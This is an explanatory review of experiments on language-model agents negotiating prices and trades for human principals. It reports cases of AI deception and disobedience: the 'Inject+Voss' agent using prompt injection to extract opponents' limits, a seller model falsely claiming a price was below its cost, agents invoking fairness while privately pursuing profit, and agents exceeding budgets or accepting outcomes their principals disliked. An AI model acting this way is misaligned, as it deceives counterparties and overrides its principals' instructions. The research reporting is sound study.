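The agents lacked a way to use this knowledge to their advantage. A good negotiator gives up something it values little but the other side wants, and asks for something it values more in return. These agents made the concession but usually gained little or nothing on their own priorities in the same turn. Sellers tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to withhold what they believed the seller wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for a term such as the car's model or the warranty, the buyer got its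 choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers did not make up for this on price. When the seller gave way on the model or the interior, the average sale price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way.

In 123 sales of the same type of car, the final price closely followed the first price anyone named and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. This is better evidence of anchoring than NegotiationArena's, because the permitted price range was the same in all these sales, so a high opening price did not simply reflect a higher cost. But Cosentino and colleagues did not set the opening prices, so something else about a game could have moved both the opening and final prices.

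They also tried to fix the problem by requiring each agent to name something to give and something to get before every offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20%, and the completed deals wasted about as much value as before. The agents could write a sensible trade but did not follow it up over several turns.

### Haggling with a program

In both of these studies, an agent's result depends on another language model. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having agents buy stock from suppliers whose prices followed fixed rules. A language model only put the suppliers' decisions into words, so an agent could not persuade a supplier to sell below its hidden minimum. Each of 18 models ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times, with the goal of ending the year as rich as possible.

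The bargaining score measures how far the agent pushed the price down from the public market price (a score of 0) towards the supplier's minimum (a score of 1). An agent that accepts the supplier's opening quote scores about 0.50. In deals with honest suppliers, the 18 models averaged between 0.596 (Kimi K2.6) and 0.811 (Claude Opus 4.7), so none came close to the supplier's minimum on average.

For one product with a market price of ¥199.75, the supplier opened at ¥149.81 and had a minimum of ¥101.27. The best bargainer's score of 0.811 corresponds to a price of about ¥120, which would capture roughly three-fifths of the gap between the opening quote and the minimum. The worst bargainer's score of 0.596 corresponds to about ¥141, which would capture about a fifth.

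The agents also did not often walk away. Only 73 of the 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, although agents also abandoned about 11% of the talks they opened.

Some of this restraint may have been sensible. Each message to suppliers took 30 minutes of a 600-minute working day, so bargaining for the last few yuan could waste time worth more than the saving. The repeat purchases are harder to justify. The researchers compared the prices in 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier with the lowest price the agent had already paid. For 16 of the 18 models, the overpayment was larger than if the same prices had come in random order, meaning that these agents tended to get worse prices over time. An agent that cared about the supplier's income might pay a steady premium, but it would have no obvious reason to grow more generous with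 each order. Forgetting is a likelier cause, since the program deleted old parts of the conversation as the year went on and most models made little use of the notebook provided.

### Why a split comes out even

A model may choose an even split out of concern for the other side. An even split can also arise without that concern, either from GPT-4's habit of splitting the difference or because both negotiators are equally poor. The experiments so far do not settle which explanation is right, but they make some more plausible than others.

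Models learn from human writing, in which people often settle arguments over money by splitting it. GPT-5.2's reasoning about fair splits is consistent with having learned this habit. But an agent's talk of fairness is weak evidence of its motives. In the supply-chain game, some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while privately reasoning about their own profit.

A better test would change what people consider fair without changing the payoffs. People largely abandon even splits in the ultimatum game when players have bid for their roles, as Güth and Kocher describe. An agent that imitates human norms should do the same, while one that only aims for the middle should still split evenly.

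Companies also train chat models to be helpful and pleasant, which may make them concede too readily. The accommodating sellers in the car negotiations seem to fit this explanation, but the buyers don't, even though they were copies of the same model. Perhaps selling to a customer resembles an assistant's ordinary work more closely than buying does, but Cosentino and colleagues did not test this.

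The supply-chain researchers doubt that this training has one general effect, because the models of the three companies lean in different directions. That rules out a uniform push in favour of buyers, but each company's training could still have its own effect. Polite wording doesn't fully explain the results, because the buyer's average share was almost the same, at 54.8%, when agents could exchange only numbers. Individual models did change, though. The share for GPT-4o-mini's buyers rose from 39.8% with messages to 64.1% with numbers alone.

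The direct test is to take one model before this training, train copies of it in different ways, and compare how the original and the copies bargain. If the original already splits evenly, the habit came from the text it learned from. The comparison is awkward to run because the original follows instructions poorly. It would need example negotiations to imitate, and those could themselves teach it to split evenly.

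The effect of round numbers has had less attention. In the camera sale used earlier, the midpoint of 50 is also the roundest number available. Roundness may also have mattered in the supply-chain game, where the median price was $40 a unit whether demand was high or low. Under the study's profit formula, an even split at the most profitable quantities would have required a price of about $43.50 with high demand and $42 with low demand. At $40, the buyer gets about 63% of the combined profit when demand is high and 58% when it is low.

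This is only a hint, because $40 is also the seller's cost plus a third, and some sellers may have priced that way. A simple test would set the seller's limit at $43 and the buyer's at $71, which puts the midpoint at $57. Agents that aim for an even split should settle near $57, and agents that tend toward round numbers should cluster at $50, $55 or $60.

Weak strategy explains more of the results than any other account. It fits the sellers who did worse with more information, the shop agents who forgot their best prices and the muted response to patience. More reasoning effort does not seem to improve it. In the supply-chain study, GPT-5.2 played 240 games each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the buyer's share was 41.4%, 37.9% and 36.5%. The differences were not statistically reliable.

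Frontier models may negotiate about as well as MBA students, according to *PieArena* (2026), which used business-school cases and collected 167 human sessions and more than 25,000 between agents. Researchers at Yale have run 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why. The university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

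An experimenter would have to show that an agent could have taken more before concluding that it prefers fairness. Suppose a seller's agent knows that the buyer is a simple program that accepts any price up to 60. The experimenter asks the agent for the most profitable price it could charge, and then lets it make an offer. If the agent answers 60 but offers to sell at 50, it is knowingly giving up money. An offer of 50 is not evidence about its preferences if it couldn't work out that the buyer would accept 60.

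The same agent should then play from the weaker position, where an even split would benefit it. An agent that holds to an even split only in that position is using fairness as a bargaining argument. An agent that errs at random will sometimes give too much and sometimes take too much. Only an agent that really prefers equality should move towards the middle from both positions.

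## What changes when agents are told to be aggressive or are shown the other side's limits?

A principal can make its agent bargain harder by rewriting its instructions. Showing the agent the other side's exact limit can have a similar effect. Some models that had divided the surplus fairly evenly take almost all of it once they know that limit. The damage depends on the rules of the talks. Agents that can answer each other's offers usually still reach a deal, though it may be very uneven. When each side names its price only once, many deals that would have benefited both sides fail.

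### Personalities, warmth and dominance

Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave GPT-4 Turbo personalities based on the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology. They ran 1,000 negotiations over a single issue and 500 over several issues. High openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism were associated with fair play. Low agreeableness and low openness were associated with pursuing one's own payoff, which they call rational play. Disagreeable agents also exploited agreeable ones.

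The agents reached a deal in 64.3% of the single-issue games and 89.0% of the multi-issue games. Aggressive bargaining also earned less in the multi-issue games. This is probably because agents negotiating several issues can gain more by trading concessions than by holding out.

Noh and Chang suggest that language models may have built-in guardrails that make fairness their default. Their experiment tests this poorly, because the basic prompt already told agents to maximise profit and showed them an example lowball offer.

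*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of negotiating prompts, reports on a competition run from MIT. The researchers invited 278 people to write prompts for negotiating agents and ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts differed. The agents negotiated the price of a table or chair, or the terms of a lease or job. Another model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests).

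Warm agents did better overall than cold agents because they reached more deals. When failed talks were included, they claimed more value in the price negotiations and earned more points in the contract negotiations, but they earned fewer points in the contract deals they completed. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal. In the price negotiations, they still did better when failed talks counted as zero. By contrast, failed talks cancelled out the extra winnings of NegotiationArena's cunning agent in the ultimatum game.

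Vaccaro and colleagues argue that dominance also raises the risk of a breakdown, but their evidence is indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. The researchers found no significant effect of dominance on any outcome other than the value an agent claimed.

These results are correlations, because the entrants chose what to put in their prompts. The contest also rewarded agents for leaving a good impression on the other side, so the most careful entrants had reason to write warm prompts. Some of the apparent benefit of warmth may come from better prompt-writing in general.

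An instruction can also change the split without mentioning tone or tactics. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the patience values written into the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. The researchers point out that a principal can choose this setting, so a firm in a hurry could tell its agent to bargain as if it could wait. But both agents in that game read the same patience values, whereas a firm that bluffed in a real negotiation would also have to convince the other side.

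Aggressive instructions had no measurable effect in Project Deal, a marketplace where Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of Anthropic's employees.

### A claim about prompts and enforcement

One paper, by Khaki and Choi, appears to directly test how aggressive prompts affect fairness. According to Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, they found that unfair outcomes are more common under "aggressive reward-maximizing prompting" and that a third party enforcing norms partly reduces them. Singh gives no figures for either finding.

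The abstract of Khaki and Choi's *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a different experiment, in which GPT-4 Turbo played buyers and sellers of both genders and four racial groups. Whichever side knew the other's gender and race made more profit than it did when neither side knew. Giving buyers an additional persona reduced the bias. The abstract does not mention reward-maximising prompts or third-party enforcement.

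The persona seems to have been a bargaining tactic. According to OwnYourAI's commercial summary of the paper, the prompt had buyers pretend to be desperate and "plead and beg", much like the desperate prompt in NegotiationArena. In the summary, buyers gained an extra $6.13 to $6.65 in profit, while sellers' earnings from Latino and White buyers differed by $1.03. The summary is a weak source, but if it is accurate, a manipulative prompt made outcomes fairer for disadvantaged buyers, which is close to the opposite of what Singh describes.

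In *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues* (2024), other researchers tested a third agent, a "remediator", that rewrites sentences that break social norms. Another model judges whether trust and the business relationship have improved. The norms concern manners, so the remediator would not correct a polite demand for 95% of the surplus.

### Knowing how far the other side can go

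"Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value in the MIT competition, succeeded partly by finding out what its opponents were prepared to offer. It got them to reveal this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a message that the other model treats as an instruction. If an opponent then proposed something worse, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that. Its opponents gave the experience some of the lowest ratings in the competition.

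*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which agents were given the information directly and the rest of the prompt was kept fixed. The test covered ten models in three kinds of market. In most of the experiments, both sides were copies of the same model, and every agent had the goal of maximising its own gain.

In their bargaining game, a seller and a buyer negotiated the price of one item. Some pairs learned only that a mutually profitable price existed, while others saw both sides' exact limits. The researchers scored each result with a scaled version of the Nash product:

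score = 4 × buyer's surplus share × seller's surplus share

An even split scores 1, and a failed negotiation scores 0. A 70–30 split scores 0.84, and a 94–6 split scores about 0.23.

Disclosing limits helped some models agree more often, as one would expect from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, under which some deals fail because limits are hidden. But the terms became much less even. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93%, while the average score of its completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. For xAI's Grok 4.7 with six messages, agreement rose from 80% to 100% and the score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Disclosure still raised the combined gains in both cases because more talks ended in a sale.

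Which side benefited depended largely on who spoke first. Each negotiation had an even number of messages, and the last could only accept or refuse, so the side that spoke first also made the final offer. With two messages, this is an ultimatum game. GPT-5.1's sellers took 97.3% of the surplus in completed deals when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. When they knew only that a profitable price existed, the figures were 68.8% and 27.4%.

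Longer talks made the division more even for most models. When both limits were visible, the score for Claude Opus 5.5's completed deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six, and GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.06 to 0.83. Grok 4.7 hardly changed, and its sellers still took 98.7% when they went first.

GPT-5.1 often used the deadline to its advantage. When it could see the other side's exact limits and six messages were allowed, 17 of its 30 negotiations reached the last possible offer, compared with 5 of 30 when the limits were hidden. In 13 of those 17, the agent demanded more in its final offer than in its previous one.

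Knowing the other side's limit helped only an agent that could act on it. In two-message games where the seller spoke first, giving the seller exact information raised its average gain for all ten models. When the buyer spoke first, giving only the seller this information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of them, since the seller could only accept or refuse. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the uninformed buyer in these games also lost the assurance that a profitable price existed.)

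A price limit is also much easier to use than a list of the buyer's priorities, because the agent can ask for a price close to the limit. The list of priorities did not help the sellers in the car negotiations.

The bargaining prompt suggested no tactics, but it told agents that there was no extra reward for agreement, equality or fairness. This pushed them away from even splits in every condition. The wording stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why disclosure changed the results, but agents with a more neutral prompt might have reacted less to disclosure.

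Disclosure also makes it harder to lie about limits. In one game without it, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost, although the seller had just noted in its private reasoning that 25 would give it a profit. It later refused 26, and the sale failed even though both sides would have gained from it. If the buyer had known the seller's cost, it could have dismissed the claim.

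### When each side names a price only once

In the auctions, Erdogan and colleagues had three buyers and three sellers each submit one price. The program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The auction stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price.

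Before bidding, some groups saw only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Others also saw the exact figures. These are the percentages of the maximum possible gains that five of the models realised:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
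| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Exact information lowered the total for all of the ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5's gains were nearly a third lower than with rankings alone, although it had divided the surplus fairly evenly when it had six messages to bargain.

To see how the losses arise, suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If neither knows the other's limit, each has reason to be cautious, because an ambitious price could lose the sale. The seller might ask for 50 and the buyer bid 70, and they trade at 60.

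Now suppose both limits are visible. The seller sees that the buyer could pay 80 and asks for 70. The buyer sees that the seller could accept 40 and bids 50. The bid is below the asking price, so there is no sale and both get nothing.

In general, a sale fails when

(value − bid) + (asking price − cost) > value − cost

The left side is the total gain that the two agents demand, and the right side is the surplus. In the example, each agent demands 30 of the 40 available, or 75%. The sale would fail even if each demanded only slightly more than half.

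The prices in the experiment fit this explanation. With exact information, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auctions still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and the agents would have realised more than 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded.

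Most of the damage occurred in markets where the smallest surplus from any worthwhile trade was 35 to 50. Agents had more room to press for a better price in these markets, and each failed sale wasted more surplus. Where the smallest surplus was only 2 to 8, exact information helped several models complete more sales, probably because they could see how little room they had to bargain.

Agents that know both limits can easily avoid the problem by splitting the surplus evenly. In the example, if both name 60, the sale goes through and neither could do better by changing its price alone. A habit of splitting evenly would therefore have earned both principals more than their agents' attempts to maximise their own payoffs.

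Mixing models did not solve the problem, so it may not arise only because copies of one model reason in the same way. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four models, and exact information lowered the total in every one, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. All these agents used low reasoning effort, so they may not have considered that the other side would press harder too.

In a further test with four models, the sellers' share of the realised gains fell when only buyers were shown the other side's exact limits, and rose when only sellers were. A principal may therefore want its own agent to see the other side's limits, even though both sides can lose when everyone sees them.

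### Trading several goods

When agents trade several goods, knowing the other side's exact values can help them find a better deal as well as claim more of it. In an example built from values that Erdogan and colleagues used, agent A has two units of X to trade and agent B has two units of Y. A values each X at 5 and each Y at 95, while B values each X at 55 and each Y at 45.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
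|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 2 X for 2 Y | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| A gives 2 X for 1 Y | 85 | 65 | 150 |

If B knows only that A prefers Y, it doesn't know the amount of X that A would give up for Y. If B knows A's exact values, it can see that A would still gain a lot from the second trade. B can more than triple its own gain by demanding that trade, but it then keeps a unit of Y that A values much more than B does. The total therefore falls by a quarter, although it is divided more evenly.

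Agents made more counteroffers of this kind when they had exact values. In markets where B had the greater opportunity to make them, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5%. The trading prompt told agents to look for a better offer rather than accept one merely because it was profitable, so these results do not show default behaviour.

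Other models used the information to find better trades. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 72.1% of the possible gains when it knew only the other side's ranking and 85.6% when it knew the exact values, and both sides benefited. With ten goods, where good trades are harder to find, knowing the exact values raised the total gains for nine of the ten models.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator. A third copy of the model, with the goal of maximising the total gain, proposed a trade that each agent could accept or refuse. When the mediator knew the exact values, the four models tested came close to the maximum. When it had less information, the agents did better by negotiating directly.

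The mediator could not enforce a norm, and its goal did not include fairness. In the example above, it would propose swapping two units for two, which produces the largest total and gives A 90% of it.

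## Who loses when one side has the stronger model?

The principal with the weaker model usually gets the worse price, whether it is buying or selling. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 broadly support this, including one in which Anthropic's employees traded their own belongings. There are apparent exceptions, such as a supply-chain buyer that earned more than a stronger buyer but faced a weaker seller. A model that does well on general reasoning tests can still be a poor buyer, so the answer also depends on what "stronger" means.

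### Six newer models in NegotiationArena

Ríos and colleagues reran the three NegotiationArena games with six models available in late 2025. These were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They kept the original prompts and the price game's limits of 40 and 60. In that game, each model played 120 games as seller and 120 as buyer, with 20 in each role against each of the six models, including a copy of itself.

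Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the second-best result as a seller but did badly as a buyer, so a principal might use it for selling and another model for buying. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. According to Ríos and colleagues, it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks, but the two models' negotiation results were far apart.

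The most lopsided result comes from the ultimatum game, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, as first player against GPT-4.1 mini, kept an average of $83.35 of the $100. Part of that advantage comes from the role, since first players nearly always came out ahead in the original experiment too.

Swapping the roles separates the two effects. If nearly all talks succeed and the effects simply add up, then

A's payoff when A goes first = 50 + role effect + model effect

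B's payoff when B goes first = 50 + role effect − model effect

Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4.1 mini kept 60 dollars when it went first against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a typical figure in the original experiment. Going first would then add about 22 dollars to an even split, and being the better model would add about 12. A split of 83–17 can therefore exaggerate the gap between two models.

Comparing first players only with other first players also removes the effect of the role. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did noticeably better than the other five models, so some of its advantage was due to the model itself.

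In the price game, whether the buyer or the seller has the advantage depends on the surplus, which the experimenter sets. Ríos and colleagues varied the surplus from 10 to 90 and had copies of the same model play each other 20 times at each size. Sellers did better when the surplus was small and buyers did better when it was large, with the switch at about 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suggest that Gemini, as a seller, places a higher subjective value on the item.

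A simpler explanation is that the seller can't see how much the buyer would pay. Suppose the seller's cost is always 40 and it sells for about 65 to any buyer who can afford it. The seller then gains about 25 every time, while a buyer with a limit of 80 gains about 15 and one with a limit of 100 gains about 35. The two sides gain equally when the limit is 90, which is a surplus of 50, as with Claude. An experimenter could therefore conclude that selling is the stronger role after testing only small surpluses, or that buying is after testing only large ones.

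Ríos and colleagues also repeated the original anchoring test, with its randomly drawn costs and limits, and put every price on a scale where 0 is the seller's cost and 1 is the buyer's limit. The rank correlation between the first price and the final one was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Making the models' wording more random did not weaken the correlation, which for Claude rose from 0.71 at the least random setting to 0.90 at the most random.

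These correlations don't establish that a seller would have earned more by opening higher, so they don't show that a model that opens well has a large advantage. The scale itself creates some of the correlation, because sellers often opened at 50 or another multiple of 5, whatever the item had cost them. If every seller opened at 50 and every sale closed at 48, the scaled prices would be 0.75 and 0.70 for an item with a cost of 20 and a limit of 60, but 0.25 and 0.20 for one with a cost of 40 and a limit of 80. The scaled prices would rise and fall together although the actual prices never changed. Both sides were also copies of one model, so the test can't show a stronger model using an anchor against a weaker one.

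### Better discounts from bigger models

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated purchases of real vehicles, electronic devices and property. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller's agent received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent also received a budget and instructions to get the lowest price it could and reject anything over the budget. Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves, with 50 products and five budgets for each pairing.

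The main measure is the price reduction rate:

price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) / retail price

A laptop that retails for $1,000 and sells for $900 has a discount of 10%. A larger discount is better for the buyer, but the buyer's share of the surplus also depends on the seller's cost. If the buyer would pay up to the retail price and the laptop cost the seller $700, a 10% discount gives the buyer a third of the surplus. If it cost $880, the same discount gives the buyer five-sixths.

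OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, followed by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. GPT-3.5 was the worst overall. The ranking changes when Zhu and colleagues add up the sellers' total profits, because o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earned the most, with 13.3 and 12 times GPT-3.5's total profit. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but lost too many sales to come near them.

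Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models provide the cleanest evidence on model strength because they differ mainly in size. Zhu and colleagues tested six versions, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger versions generally got bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers, both when negotiating with each other and when negotiating with DeepSeek-R1.

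The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9. This may be because only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which left even a clever buyer with little information to bargain with. If the same pattern holds in real shops, customers will gain little by paying for a better agent, while shops will gain a lot. However, both comparisons used GPT-3.5 as the fixed opponent, and a stronger opponent might have changed the pattern.

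### Breaking the budget

Zhu and colleagues found that some agents made deals that their instructions prohibited. Some buyers spent more than their budget or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers sold below cost.

The five budgets make these failures easy to see. For the $1,000 laptop with a wholesale cost of $700, they would be:

| Budget rule | Budget | Is there a price within both limits? | Smallest discount the budget allows |
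|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times retail | $1,200 | Yes | None |
| Retail | $1,000 | Yes | None |
| Halfway between retail and wholesale | $850 | Yes | 15% |
| Wholesale | $700 | Only $700 exactly | 30% |
| 0.8 times wholesale | $560 | No | 44% |

With the lowest budget, the buyer's limit is $560 and the seller loses money below $700, so every sale breaks at least one side's instructions and the right result is no sale. Yet sellers that used GPT-3.5 or the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 closed more deals than average at every budget, including this one, so some of the deals they closed were ones they should have refused.

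Larger budgets also led to worse deals for buyers. Zhu and colleagues report that buyers with high budgets gave in sooner, although they still had instructions to get the lowest price. Buyers with smaller budgets got significantly larger discounts on the same products.

Some of that difference is arithmetic, because a buyer that obeys an $850 budget can only buy at a discount of at least 15%. Comparing the two highest budgets is more informative, since neither forces a discount. If agents with $1,200 paid more than agents with $1,000, they were treating the higher limit as a reason to spend more. A principal could protect itself by giving its agent a budget lower than the true one, at the risk of missing some worthwhile purchases.

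To estimate what a weak agent costs its principal, Zhu and colleagues used two DeepSeek-R1 agents as the baseline, then replaced one with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Weak sellers conceded much more to the strong buyer. The comparison used only 39 cases that every pairing completed, so it leaves out sales that a weak agent lost altogether.

### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which, unlike in all of the experiments above, people owned the goods and had to live with the deals. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody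 could step in or approve a deal.

The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants did not learn which market it was until they had completed a survey. Agents in that market struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

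Users were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, and the same people listed much the same possessions in every market, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to reflect who they were or what they owned. These are Anthropic's estimates of the difference Opus made. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

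| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average item cost $20.05, so the better model was worth about 13% of the price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. As a check, Anthropic compared the prices of 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku. On average, they sold for $3.64 more through Opus.

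The advantage was about equal in the two roles, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. If both sides upgraded from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would nearly cancel and the price would rise by only 23 cents. This assumes that the effects are additive, as Anthropic's calculation does. An upgrade therefore benefits a principal financially mainly when the other side doesn't upgrade.

Besides getting worse prices, Haiku users missed sales that could have benefited both sides.

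Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates could be inflated, because it assigned the models at random but not the deals. An Opus agent may have been better at finding the most eager buyer, which would raise its prices even if it haggled no better. The experiment was also limited to volunteers from one company, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues, and to two models from the same developer.

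### Losses that people do not notice

Haiku's users seemed unaware that they had done worse. Participants scored the fairness of individual deals between 1 and 7, where a score at either end meant that one of the two sides had been treated unfairly. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4.

Like the seller's average advantage, an average on this scale can hide unfair deals, because ratings of 2 and 6 also average 4. The spread of the ratings would be more informative.

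Other survey questions avoid this problem. Participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. Chance could explain this split, but with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Perhaps people noticed the difference a little, and the survey was too small to detect it.

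The amounts at stake were also modest. In the market that counted, each person averaged about five deals. At roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost its principal about $14, and getting a book or bicycle they really wanted could easily outweigh that loss. One participant's agent made a mistake unrelated to haggling when it bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

Still, these participants could compare four outcomes for the same wish list, which most customers won't be able to do. Someone who sends an agent to buy a used bicycle sees only one price and can't know that a better agent would have paid $20 less. Dissatisfaction alone is therefore unlikely to alert people to a weak agent. They would need a comparison, such as recent prices for similar items or a rerun of the same negotiation with a different model.

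### Better instructions for a weaker model

A principal who can't afford a stronger model might hope to compensate with tougher instructions. Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, since they were trading with colleagues. Others wanted their agents to bargain hard, and one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify those who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

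Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Their sold items fetched about $6 more. But aggressive sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and after Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also easily be due to chance.

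Adjusting for asking price may have removed part of the effect of aggressive instructions. A high asking price is an aggressive tactic if the seller would accept much less, but it could also just mean that the item was worth more. The data can't separate these explanations, because participants chose their own instructions, whereas the company assigned the models at random. The estimated effect of aggression on the chance of a sale was nearly as large as that of Opus, 5.2 percentage points against 6.6, and neither was significant. Project Deal therefore provides stronger support for the claim that the model changed prices than for the claim that instructions changed nothing.

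The finding also conflicts with other work. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompts affected how well their agents performed. In the MIT competition, agents using the same model got very different results with different prompts. The competition's entrants were trying to write winning prompts, whereas Project Deal's participants made a few remarks in a short interview.

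Project Swap, the September 2026 sequel to Project Deal, was a more controlled test. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a short chat with Claude about their reading and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. Each also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check the outcome against their tastes. The company then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, a comparison that Project Deal's four markets could not provide.

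The instructions also seem to have had some effect, though less than the model. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that ranked lower on their principal's list so that every agent could get one. Their principals ended up with less interesting books and may not have approved.

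The market's main weakness, though, was in judging what principals wanted rather than in haggling. After the short chat, an agent's ranking of two books agreed with its principal's 61% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%. Anthropic attributes most of the shortfall to what the agents did not know about the people they represented. If an agent misjudges which book its principal prefers, a longer conversation might help that principal more than a stronger model would.

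### Aggression, better offers or fewer mistakes

A stronger agent could win because it bargains more ruthlessly, chooses better prices or makes fewer errors. All three would raise its payoff, but they call for different remedies. For example, rules against threats would not help a buyer whose agent mistakenly exceeds its budget.

Mistakes explain some of the gap among weaker models, since some agents bought above the retail price or sold below cost. The smallest Qwen models probably lost a lot this way, and GPT-3.5 misread its goal when selling in the original NegotiationArena. This explanation is less convincing for Haiku 4.5, because its sellers typically completed sensible sales at a lower price and Anthropic does not report agents repeatedly breaking their limits.

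Two examples from Project Deal suggest that Opus chose better prices. It listed a lab-grown ruby for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby for $40 and agreed to $35 after a buyer haggled. Opus's opening price was high but hardly extreme, since a buyer paid more.

The other example is a broken folding bicycle, which Opus sold for $65 and Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38. The Opus seller opened at $75, the buyer offered $55 and they split the difference. When agents bargain this way, a higher opening price can raise the final price without any threats or insults. But Anthropic chose these examples because they were striking, and they don't show how much of the average advantage came from opening prices.

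The evidence for aggression is weaker. Ríos and colleagues measured offers and payoffs but did not count threats, insults or bluffs, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.35 dollars could reflect relentless demands or an opponent that conceded immediately. GPT-4.1 mini's poor results in the price game suggest that its own weakness was at least part of the reason. Project Deal found no clear benefit from aggressive instructions, and Project Swap found a small one. Neither result rules out that a stronger model bargains more aggressively without being told to.

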